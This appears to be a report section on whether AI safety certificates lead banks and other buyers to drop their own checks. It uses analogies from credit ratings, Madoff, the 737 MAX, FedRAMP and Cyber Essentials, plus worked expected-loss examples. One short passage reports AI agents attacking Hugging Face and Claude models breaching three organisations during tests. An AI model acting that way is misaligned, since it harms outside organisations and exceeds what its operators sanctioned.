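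Ratings may also have changed how sellers behaved. Without ratings, a bank can show confidence in its loans by keeping some of them, since it will share any losses. *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2018) shows in a model that banks keep less of their loans when ratings are informative, and may sell them all if ratings are accurate enough. A bank that keeps none of its loans has less reason to choose borrowers carefully, which a buyer could miss. An AI developer with a respected certificate might likewise offer customers weaker warranties, because it no longer needs them to win trust.

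### Investors kept using ratings after the rules changed

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules wherever possible. If the rules had been the only reason for using ratings, investors should have used them less afterwards.

Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2020), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in Financial Markets*, searched the documents that set out what managers of American bond funds may buy. Between 2010 and 2018, 93% of these documents referred to credit ratings. The share of funds that did not use ratings fell from one in ten in 2010 to one in seventeen in 2018. Existing funds added references to ratings, and new funds used ratings more than the funds that closed did.

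Baghai and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why sophisticated investors kept using ratings. They may still have trusted ratings of ordinary bonds, since the worst losses were on complex securities that most of these funds did not hold. They may have found no practical replacement. Or they may have kept using ratings as a convention, because everyone understands the scale and a fund that used a different one would be harder to compare with others.

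The study describes a trend and cannot show what would have happened if the rules had stayed the same. It also does not show that fund managers did fewer checks. A manager whose mandate requires investment-grade bonds can still research each eligible bond. The clients who rely on the mandate may check less, but the study did not measure their research or their losses.

Other evidence suggests that investors do check ratings when they can. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) compared ratings paid for by borrowers with ratings paid for by investors. Investors demanded a higher yield when the borrower-paid rating was the more favourable of the two, in effect using the investor-paid rating to correct it.

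Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai (2012), in *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?*, examined firms whose debt came to be covered by *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Investors can use the prices of these contracts as a running estimate of the firm's risk. Once swaps on a firm's debt had started trading, its shares fell significantly less when a rating agency downgraded it. Traders may have already learned the bad news from the swap price. Swaps also tend to exist for large firms that investors already know a lot about, which could itself explain the smaller falls, but the paper reduces this problem by comparing the same firms before and after swap trading began.

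Neither study shows that ratings caused people to stop making their own checks. Both suggest that reliance on ratings depends on whether another source of information is available. AI buyers have few such sources so far, because no market price gives a running estimate of how likely a developer's agent is to fail.

### Madoff and the examinations that found nothing

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, paid withdrawals with new clients' money and sent clients statements of trades he had never made. His fraud collapsed in December 2008, and clients lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in, before later recoveries.

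The SEC's inspector general published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* in August 2009. Since 1992 the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never checked with an independent third party whether his supposed trades had taken place, though doing so could have exposed the fraud.

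Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. The SEC's inspector general concluded that the examinations gave him credibility and encouraged people to invest. The SEC had never certified him, and US law forbids registered investment advisers from claiming government approval. But because the SEC took no action, investors inferred that it had found nothing wrong, and few of them could have known that it had not checked the right things.

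Examiners who never check whether a trader's trades exist cannot tell whether the trader is honest. A developer's claim that a government institute has tested its model could similarly mislead a bank if the tests did not cover the risks that matter to the bank.

The Madoff case is limited evidence that SEC examinations led investors to stop making their own checks. The inspector general also found private firms that had done basic research on Madoff and decided not to invest, even though they had no legal power to demand records, so some investors kept checking despite the examinations. Others might not have checked anyway, because many came through friends, charities or funds that earned fees for sending him money, and his steady returns were attractive in themselves. A single fraud with no comparison group cannot show how many investors would have stayed away if the SEC had never visited.

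Some investors later sued the US government for the SEC's negligence. Federal courts dismissed the claims, mainly because the law protects an agency's discretionary decisions, including how it conducts an investigation. The Second Circuit upheld one dismissal in *Molchatsky v. United States* (2013). The investors had received no guarantee, and they had no right to compensation for a careless examination.

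### The Boeing 737 MAX and shared reliance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It relied heavily on Boeing's own staff, because US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software acted on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. This contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

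An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. Information about the system was scattered across documents, and the agency had been too little involved to assess the software independently.

Other countries had also relied on the FAA. Under agreements between aviation authorities, a country that imports an aircraft usually examines selected questions itself and accepts the original certifier's findings on the rest. This avoids much repeated work. But an airline that saw approvals from several countries could have overestimated how many independent examinations the aircraft had passed, because on some points all of those approvals may have been based on the same work by Boeing.

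After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The EU's aviation agency did its own design review and test flights. It allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. China's airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Other authorities could therefore examine the aircraft more closely when they chose to, though political tensions may also have contributed to China's delay.

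The case does not show that the deliberate reduction in checks caused the disaster. A full European review in 2017 might also have missed the fault. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the pilots might have deceived a second examiner too. Authorities had also accepted each other's certificates for years while air travel became safer. A single failure cannot show whether mutual acceptance makes flying more dangerous overall.

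AI certificates could have the same weakness if governments start to recognise one another's schemes. AI examiners would also lack much of what aviation authorities had, including decades of accident records and established tests. A bank shown certificates from two countries should therefore ask whether the second examiner tested the model or only read the first examiner's report.

### Lenders and government suppliers

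Lenders to government suppliers are a closer comparison for a bank that reads an AI developer's certificate, because in both cases someone else has already audited the borrower. The US government may examine a supplier's accounts, business systems, management procedures and compliance with its contracts. It does this for its own purposes, but the supplier's lenders also benefit.

Cohen and colleagues (2022) asked whether banks relax their terms as a result. They found that large American firms with major government customers get loans with fewer covenants and pricing provisions than firms with major corporate customers, according to a summary in *Government procurement contracts, external audit certification, and financing of small- and medium-sized enterprises* (Kinyua, Changwony and Campbell, 2024). A covenant is a promise to the lender, for example to keep debt below a certain level. A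 pricing provision changes the interest rate if the borrower's condition changes. Both give the lender a reason to keep watching the borrower after making the loan.

This is direct evidence of lighter checks, at least in the contract, and Cohen and colleagues interpret it as government audits replacing some of the lender's scrutiny. It is not evidence of worse outcomes, because lighter terms could be justified if audited suppliers are safer.

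There are other possible explanations. The US government almost always pays its bills, so a firm that sells to it may be a safer borrower even if nobody audits it. Government contracts may also go to better-managed firms. Samuels (2021), which Kinyua and colleagues also discuss, found that the quality of firms' financial reports improved when they first won a government contract, so lenders may relax their contract terms because they have better information, not because they trust the government's audit. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the audit.

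The pattern may not hold for smaller firms or in other countries. Kinyua and colleagues analysed 102,031 survey responses from businesses around the world, collected between 2007 and 2021. Their abstract links government contracts to more difficulty in getting finance overall, but their introduction links them to less. The paper consistently reports that the effect differs between richer and poorer countries, with contracts helping firms in poorer ones. The survey also records how difficult managers thought it was to get finance, not how carefully lenders examined their firms.

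An AI developer that sells to the government could present its government contracts to other customers in a similar way. A procurement audit might support a bank's view of the developer's accounts, but it would be much weaker evidence of how an AI agent behaves, unless the auditors had tested the agent for a similar use.

### Loan guarantees in Japan

A guarantee gives a lender a different reason to stop checking. The lender can know that a borrower is weak and lend anyway, because the guarantor will pay if the borrower defaults.

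During the 2008 financial crisis, Japan planned almost £250 billion of loans under its Emergency Credit Guarantee programme. Small firms applied to a government-backed guarantee corporation, which could cover up to 100% of a bank loan. According to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate case study*, Ono, Uesugi and Yasuda (2013) matched firms in the programme with similar firms outside it, using information such as sales, age and credit scores, and compared how the two groups changed after 2008.

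The results depended on which bank made the loan. Many Japanese firms have a *main bank*, which monitors them closely and may rescue them in a crisis. When a different bank made the guaranteed loan, the firm's access to credit improved, but its performance did not. When the main bank made the guaranteed loan, it cut its other lending to the firm, which offset the new loan. The firm's sales and employment also did worse than those of similar firms outside the programme.

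What Works Growth suggests that main banks used their knowledge of weaker firms to move the risk to the programme. For example, a main bank worried about a ¥50 million loan to a firm could make the firm a new guaranteed loan of the same amount and let it repay the old one. The firm has no more credit than before, but taxpayers now bear the loss if it fails.

Bellucci and colleagues found the reverse in Italy, where a public award affected interest rates mainly for borrowers the bank hardly knew. The difference makes sense because a well-informed bank learns little from a certificate but can use a guarantee to pass on risks that only it can see.

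The Japanese study gives moderately strong evidence of worse outcomes at firms that borrowed from their main bank. It is weaker evidence about whether banks reduced their checks, because it did not measure how closely they monitored their clients. Main banks may have continued to watch weak firms but stopped rescuing them. Or they may have arranged guaranteed loans for firms that were already getting worse in ways the researchers could not observe, in which case the loans did not cause the decline. What Works Growth gives the method three out of five for this reason. The study also covers only about a year after the programme began.

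### Deposit insurance in the early United States

Deposit insurance gives the clearest evidence that people stop checking when someone else covers their losses. Between 1908 and 1917, eight American states set up funds to repay depositors if a bank failed. State-chartered banks could join, but nationally chartered banks in the same places could not. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) uses this difference to compare insured banks with uninsured ones.

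Depositors moved their money out of uninsured banks that looked weak, but they were much less concerned about the condition of insured banks. During a boom in farm prices around the First World War, insured banks attracted deposits from their uninsured competitors and took more risk. Prices then collapsed, many banks failed, and by 1930 all the state insurance funds had closed.

This case shows both fewer checks and worse outcomes, and the comparison between insured and uninsured banks supports a causal interpretation. The collapse in farm prices would have hurt rural banks with or without insurance, but it does not explain why insured banks had taken more risk than uninsured ones nearby. Adverse selection is a more serious alternative explanation, because riskier banks had more reason to join in states where membership was voluntary. Part of the difference in risk may therefore have existed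 before the insurance did.

A bank that relies on an AI certificate with no guarantee still bears its own losses, so it has more reason to keep making its own checks than insured depositors did, since they had little to lose. The bank's purchasing manager may have less reason to check if the certificate is enough to deflect blame.

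## How customers, investors and insurers would read an AI safety certificate

Few people have had to act on an AI safety certificate yet. Researchers have tested AI trust labels on individual users, but most of the evidence about companies, insurers and investors comes from certificates for other kinds of technology.

### Individual users

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. Survey respondents reported more trust in an AI system, and more willingness to use it, when it carried a label showing that it had passed an audit. The effect was larger where a mistake would be serious. But the situations were hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing if they trusted a label too much.

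A year later, Wischnewski and colleagues found that certification labels had no effect on trust in AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labelling, contrasts the two results. One possible explanation is that a label raises trust only in a system people would otherwise doubt. If so, a label might raise trust in an unknown company's invoice agent, but not in one from a developer the customer already trusts.

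*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people would do with money as well as what they said. The 520 participants, recruited in Germany, imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it a bank's advisor should invest for them. One group had an automated advisor with no certificate. A second had the same advisor with a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know for inspecting cars, and a third had it with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. A fourth group had a certified human advisor.

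On average, participants gave €51,673 to the automated advisor without a certificate and €54,454 to the one with a TÜV certificate. Their stated trust was 3.16 out of 5 without the certificate and 3.06 with it. The three automated advisors did not differ significantly on either measure.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because people's answers varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests the certificate could have lowered the average investment by about €5,000 or raised it by about €10,000. The money was also imaginary, and every participant earned about €3 whatever they chose.

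The certificate may have had little effect because the researchers told participants that TÜV had checked standards and processes, and that this did not ensure that the advisor worked correctly. A developer's sales page is unlikely to include that warning.

Participants responded much more to results. The researchers later told half of them that the advisor had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust then differed substantially between the two groups. Judging by results is reasonable for a routine service, but a bank cannot wait for a major fraud to find out whether its agent is safe.

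Labels can also make people believe things the certifier never examined. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it led customers to expect better products. In the newer experiment, the TÜV certificate did not raise trust, so there was no sign of a similar mistake. The mathematical proof did make participants feel they understood the advisor better, although few of them could have followed it.

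People's stated trust can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Among 2,610 participants, the two labels that warned of this tendency lowered stated trust by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A certificate might work differently from a warning, but an experiment that only asks about trust could still misjudge how a certificate changes behaviour.

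All these experiments measured trust or reliance, not whether people stopped checking. A user might trust a certified agent more and still read every payment, or stop reading without trusting it more. Researchers could test this by asking people to approve a set of payments, some of them fraudulent, and counting how many they open with and without a certificate on display.

### US agencies share one review

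US government agencies rely on shared reviews when they buy cloud services, which store data and run software on the supplier's computers. Each agency used to vet these services itself, but in 2011 the government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could reuse a single review. The supplier hires a FedRAMP-approved assessor. An agency that wants the service can then do its own review and start using it, and FedRAMP makes the final check before listing the service as authorised.

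Since December 2022, the FedRAMP Authorization Act has required agencies to presume that the security assessment behind an existing authorisation is adequate for their own decisions. Each agency remains responsible for its own security and can ask for more if it can show a need.

In 2026 ProPublica investigated how FedRAMP had handled GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the services encrypt data as it moves between servers. They asked about the email service first, and former reviewers say they never got enough detail even for that.

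FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High in December 2024.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that its authorised products meet the requirements. Its representative blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. ProPublica relied partly on anonymous sources but also reviewed internal documents, including a summary of the second team's findings.

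FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High largely because agencies were already using it. Agencies could deploy it during the review, so by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted several of them. An AI certifier would face similar pressure if banks and hospitals already depended on a model when the examination began. Readers can therefore learn more from a certificate if the certifier could have refused it without causing much disruption.

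The official assessments may also have left out some of what the assessors knew. Microsoft hired and paid two assessors in turn, and a former FedRAMP reviewer says both privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its assessment and denies it would approve a product it could not fully examine. If the reviewer is right, an agency that read only the official assessment would not have known that the assessors lacked information.

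It was also unclear who was supposed to decide whether GCC High was safe enough. FedRAMP attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks and telling them to review the evidence carefully. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and if they rely on FedRAMP instead, nobody decides whether the product is safe enough.

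This is good evidence about one examination, but it does not show how much agencies reduced their own checks overall. The investigation reports no break-in to GCC High. Chinese hackers did break into GCC, a cheaper version that FedRAMP had also authorised, but separate reviews by each agency might have missed the weakness too.

### British buyers saved some time on checks

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme provides figures on how much buyers reduce their checks. This government-backed certificate covers five basic protections against common internet attacks, such as keeping software up to date. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. Certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the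 12 months to June 2025, according to the UK government.

Pye Tait Consulting's official evaluation, *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders. Those that vetted potential suppliers estimated how long the vetting took and how much time a supplier's certificate saved them.

| Buyer's staff | Time spent on an uncertified supplier | Time saved if the supplier has the basic certificate | Time saved if it has Plus |
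|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 216 minutes | 67 minutes (31%) | 78 minutes (36%) |
| 10–49 | 234 minutes | 49 minutes (21%) | 75 minutes (32%) |
| 50–249 | 324 minutes | 58 minutes (18%) | 107 minutes (33%) |
| 250 or more | 312 minutes | 50 minutes (16%) | 78 minutes (25%) |
| All | 264 minutes | 58 minutes (22%) | 84 minutes (32%) |

On average, buyers still spent more than two-thirds of their usual time on a supplier with the Plus certificate. They saved less time with the basic certificate, which makes sense because it rests on self-assessment. But the smallest firms treated the two certificates almost the same. These firms may be the least able to judge what the basic certificate is worth.

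The figures are rough because respondents estimated their own time. All of them had also held a certificate, so they may trust the scheme more than other buyers do. The survey doesn't show which checks they dropped. Skipping a question that the certificate already answers does little harm, but a buyer that no longer asks how the supplier will handle its customers' data could lose a lot.

Pye Tait Consulting interviewed 33 certificate holders after the survey, and over half said the scheme's requirements had prompted them to increase security checks on their suppliers. Other holders found that their own customers' questionnaires were just as long as before. One large company said that being certified had never allowed it to skip any of a customer's questions.

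The certificate may become more common in banks' supply chains. Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and several other British banks have promoted it in a joint statement with the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency.

### Fewer claims, but perhaps from more careful firms

The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting quotes an estimate, based on claims in 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A later figure of 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, according to the NCSC. In a speech published by the UK government, a minister cited the 92% figure when announcing that the government could now prove the scheme's effectiveness.

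The claims figures do not prove this, because firms choose whether to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the responsible ministry's summary of the official evaluation, acknowledges that certified firms may already have been more inclined towards good security.

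In a hypothetical example, careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 12.5. If every certified firm is careful and every uncertified firm is careless, certified firms will make 92% fewer claims than uncertified firms, even if certification itself prevents none.

The protections themselves probably help. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the protections countered 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. But the study tested the protections, and a firm that assesses itself may not have applied them properly.

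The minister also said that organisations have fewer incidents involving their suppliers when they require those suppliers to hold the certificate. The evaluation gives this claim little support. Only 8% of the certificate holders who answered had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and more than half could not tell.

An insurer can use the claims figures even if the certificate prevents no attacks, because it needs to predict how often a firm will claim, and careful firms tend to be certified. But a large discount for certified firms would give careless firms a reason to get the basic certificate. Certified firms might then make more claims than the earlier figures suggest.

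### Insurers

Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. These exclusions depend on whether AI contributed to the loss, so a developer's certificate would not restore the cover. A bank using a certified agent would therefore still need to check whether its own policy covers losses involving AI.

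Some specialist firms examine AI systems themselves. Armilla began offering AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected and causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with certification under its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

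An examiner that has to pay for failures has more reason to be strict than one that only collects a fee. But specialist firms often arrange policies that other insurers back, and the firm that examines the agent has less reason to be strict if it passes all of the risk to those insurers.

An insurer would probably learn less from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than from a test of the agent. The certificate could help an underwriter find out whether anyone monitors the agent or reports incidents, but not estimate how often the agent will make an expensive mistake.

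Cyber Essentials offers a small example of how a general certificate can help. Kirbys Solicitors, a law firm in Yorkshire, told Pye Tait Consulting that its certificate had made it easier to get separate cyber insurance. The law firm's broker said the certificate showed insurers that the firm took the risk seriously. This is one firm's experience, and it does not show that the firm paid a lower premium.

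Cyber Essentials also comes with £25,000 of free insurance for British organisations with a turnover below £20 million. The certified firm holds the policy, so a customer that relied on the certificate normally cannot claim directly. If an AI certificate came with insurance, the bank would need to know whether the policy covered the developer's costs or the bank's own losses, and up to what amount.

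### Investors

Lawyers have begun to advise investors on how to use AI audits. A guide on Mondaq to California's new laws suggests asking whether a company has commissioned an audit, which framework the auditor used, what the audit found and how the company fixed any problems. It recommends further questions if the company has left problems unresolved or has no audit. Under this advice, the audit is a starting point for the investor's own checks, but the guide does not show what investors do in practice.

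Some investors would struggle to understand an AI safety certificate. In the venture-capital survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, only 27% of respondents felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI. The others would gain most from a reliable certificate, but they may also find it hardest to recognise an unreliable one. A large fund could hire someone to read the audit report.

Economists often measure investors' reactions with an *event study*, which compares a company's share price just before and after an announcement and adjusts for movements in the wider market. This method does not suit frontier developers well. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in the summer of 2026, so their shares had no daily market price. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but news about their advertising businesses could easily hide the effect of one AI model's certificate on their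 share prices.

### Revenue grew after the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

OpenAI's sales still appear to have grown quickly. The Business Times reported in August that its annualised revenue was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the figure was close to $70 billion by the end of September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The two reports may not measure revenue in the same way.

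The revenue figures do not show whether buyers care about safety or would take a certificate into account, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the incidents. Some customers also had contracts that they could not quickly leave. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic would not have avoided the problem, since both had disclosed incidents.

Customers may also have become more careful without spending less. A bank that stopped its agent from releasing payments might still pay the developer the same fee. Other customers may have reasoned that the incidents happened during the developers' own tests, under conditions that differed from ordinary use.

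Comparing customers' behavior before and after the disclosures would give better evidence. If buyers care about safety, those that let AI agents act on their own should have cancelled contracts or tightened permissions more often than those that only use AI to draft text.

### The case for certification and the buyers who may not care

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification would let buyers reward safety work they currently cannot see. They compared ten existing schemes and tools, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Most did well on managing risk, but only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certification scheme, earned the top mark for giving buyers a signal they could use. None required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects.

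One proposal is an independent certificate with several tiers. To reach a higher tier, a company would need stronger evidence of good results in actual use, including benefits as well as low risk.

Evidence of benefits would help a hospital choose a diagnostic tool, but a rating that combines benefits with safety could mislead a reader worried about one particular danger. One model for the proposal is LEED, which rates buildings by giving points in several categories and does not require a perfect score in any of them. A bank would not want an AI agent to earn a high rating for saving staff time if forged invoices could easily fool it. The proposal's minimum requirements on risk would prevent this if they covered that danger.

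Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certification might change little if buyers keep choosing on price, convenience, speed or brand. They propose building the certificate into purchasing rules, investors' due diligence, insurance pricing and regulation. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a company protects its customers' data, which became almost compulsory when large companies started to demand it from suppliers.

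Requirements like these would probably create demand for certification. In DSIT's summary, 35% of Cyber Essentials users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, the most common reason.

If a bank's purchasing rules required a certificate, suppliers would need one whether or not it gave the bank useful information, as with credit ratings. A purchasing team that only has to confirm that the certificate exists has little reason to read the report behind it. To avoid this, the rules could require the supplier to hand over the full audit report and could name a bank employee who must review it before the bank signs the contract.

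## Deciding which checks to keep

Once the bank has read the certificate and the audit report behind it, it still has to choose which of its own checks to pay for. A check is worth making when:

(probability that the developer is deficient) × (share of deficiencies the check finds) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

### One bank and one check

Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside test of the invoice agent costs $50,000 and finds 60% of deficiencies. Using a deficient developer would cost the bank $2 million, all of which it avoids if the test finds the problem before the bank signs. The test is worth its cost if the probability that the developer is deficient is higher than $50,000 / (0.6 × $2 million), or about 4.2%.

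Without a certificate, the bank puts the probability at 10%, so it pays for the test. When it sees a certificate, it assumes the false-pass rate is 30%, which lowers the probability to 3.4%, as calculated earlier, so it drops the test. But if the false-pass rate is really 80%, the probability is 8.6%, and the bank should have kept the test.

| Probability that the developer is deficient | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test, plus its cost | Cheaper choice |
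|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no certificate) | $200,000 | $130,000 | Test |
| 3.4% (certificate as good as the bank believes) | $68,000 | $77,000 | Don't test |
| 8.6% (certificate worse than the bank believes) | $171,000 | $118,000 | Test |

Dropping the test cuts the bank's expected cost from $130,000 to $68,000 if the certificate is as good as the bank believes. If the certificate is worse, the bank's expected loss is $171,000, and it would have been better off if the certificate had never existed.

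The bank will rarely know the false-pass rate, but a rough estimate may be enough. With these figures, it should drop the test only if the rate is below about 37%. In Gujarat, at least 65% of pollution violations got past auditors whom the plants chose and paid. If a bank knows only that the developer chose and paid the AI certifier, it has little reason to assume a rate below 37%.

### Estimating what a check is worth

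The share of deficiencies that a check finds should be a share of those the certifier missed. If the $50,000 test mostly repeats the certifier's work, it might find 60% of all deficiencies but only 15% of those the certifier missed. The break-even probability would then be about 17%, and the bank should drop the test even if the certificate is poor. A different test, such as one that uses the bank's own invoices, might be a better use of the money.

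The loss should include harm to the bank's clients. If clients bore half of the $2 million loss and the bank ignored their share, its break-even probability would double to 8.3%. The bank would then drop some tests that are worth running when its clients' losses are counted.

The bank can also reduce the size of the loss. If the agent can only prepare payments and an employee has to release them, a deficiency might cost $200,000 instead of $2 million. The break-even probability rises to 42%, so the bank no longer needs the expensive test. Limiting what the agent can do may be cheaper than investigating its developer, provided the employee reads the payments before releasing them.

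The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses similar reasoning in its November 2026 framework for examiners. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences. A simple agent that can start transactions could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not create new requirements for banks.

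US regulators also accept that some checks are not worth doing. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers in September 2026, partly because some banks had applied heightened oversight to all suppliers regardless of risk. Under the proposal, a bank could accept some risk where reducing it further would be impractical.

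### When ten banks stop checking

One bank's decision can affect the others. Suppose ten banks are considering the same developer, and each would lose $2 million if the developer were deficient. Each bank can run a check that costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a deficiency, independently of the other banks' checks.

If each bank considers only its own check, the check is worth 10% × 20% × $2 million, or $40,000. All ten banks therefore check, and a deficient developer goes undetected only 11% of the time (0.8^10). A certificate with a 30% false-pass rate lowers the probability of a deficiency from 10% to 3.4%. Each check is now worth only about $13,600, so all ten banks stop checking. A deficient developer now goes undetected whenever the certifier passes it, which happens 30% of the time.

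Each bank in this example follows the rule correctly and does not overrate the certificate, but it counts only its own loss. A bank that finds a fault can warn the other nine or persuade the developer to fix it. If the banks counted all ten losses, nine of the ten checks would still be worth making after the certificate appeared.

### Free-riding among banks

The example assumes the banks ignore one another when they decide whether to check. If they expect to hear about each other's findings, some will *free-ride*, which means relying on checks that other banks pay for.

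Suppose three banks have already decided to check. There is a 51% chance that all three will miss a deficiency, so a fourth check is worth 51% of $40,000, or about $20,500, which is just above its cost. A fifth check would be worth only about $16,400, so the other six banks don't check. With four checks, a deficient developer escapes detection 41% of the time. With the certificate, all four banks stop checking and save $80,000 in total, yet a deficient developer escapes only 30% of the time.

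Whether a certificate reduces total scrutiny therefore depends partly on what customers would have done without it. There is some evidence that banks do not free-ride much on each other's checks of ordinary suppliers. *FinReg Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Forvis Mazars, reports that many banks ask the same technology companies for similar information. But these checks are unlikely to be independent, and ten banks that send the same questionnaire may learn little more than one. If all ten checks in the example could find only the same 20% of deficiencies, a deficient developer would escape detection 80% of the time however many banks checked, and the certificate would be a great improvement.

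The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, is working with trade associations on a scheme to reduce this duplication. An independent assessor would examine a supplier once, and many banks could reuse the result. As with California's scheme for AI auditors, the proposed certificate would not be an official endorsement, and each bank would remain responsible for its own checks.

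Banks can also share the cost of a deeper check. *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019) explains that the European Banking Authority (EBA) allows *pooled audits*, which several clients of one supplier organise together. If the ten banks split the cost of the $50,000 test, each pays $5,000, and the break-even probability falls from 4.2% to 0.42%. The test is then worth running even on a developer with a good certificate. If it still finds 60% of the deficiencies that the certifier misses, a deficient developer passes both examinations 12% of the time. This makes the shared test almost as good as ten separate checks, at a quarter of the cost.

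A pooled audit works best for faults that would affect every customer. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in 2023, lets banks investigate suppliers jointly but calls for each bank to consider what the findings mean for its own use. The regulators also remind banks that cooperation must comply with competition law. A bank could still refuse to pay and hope to hear the result, so the group might share the report only with members that paid.

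### When everyone relies on one certifier

Customers that rely on the same certifier can suffer *correlated failure*, in which one mistake harms many of them at once. Suppose ten banks each use a different developer, and the same certifier has certified all ten developers. Each bank has a 3.4% chance of losing $2 million, so their combined expected loss is $680,000.

If the developers' faults are unrelated, there is about a 0.4% chance that three or more banks will lose money. But if any fault would come from the same gap in the certifier's test, either all the developers have the fault or none do. There is then a 3.4% chance that all ten banks will lose money, for a total of $20 million. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, an insurer that covers all ten banks needs enough money to pay ten claims at once.

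A joint failure could also increase each bank's loss. If ten banks switch off their agents in the same week, they will compete for the same replacement suppliers and temporary staff. A backup agent from another developer may not help if it passed the same faulty test. Some banking supervisors already fear that cyberattacks or rogue agents could threaten financial stability, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which cites unnamed sources.

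A second certifier reduces this danger only if it works differently from the first and developers have to pass both examinations, not just the more lenient one. If two certifiers each pass 30% of deficient developers and their mistakes are independent, only 9% get past both. If they use the same benchmark, the share could remain close to 30%.

A single certifier sees problems at many developers, and once it discovers a gap in its test, it can recheck all of them. The bank benefits from this rechecking only if someone discovers the gap, so customers have good reason to keep some varied checks of their own.

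### What the certificate can replace

The certificate can replace much of the bank's work checking the developer's general controls, such as how the developer screens staff, protects the model's weights, approves releases and handles incidents. These controls are much the same for every customer, and a certifier with good access can check them better than the bank can.

The bank should still do its own checks occasionally. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the EBA's guidelines, financial institutions must not rely solely on certificates and audit reports over time. The bank could have its own auditor test one important control every year or two, perhaps jointly with other customers.

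### What the bank still has to check

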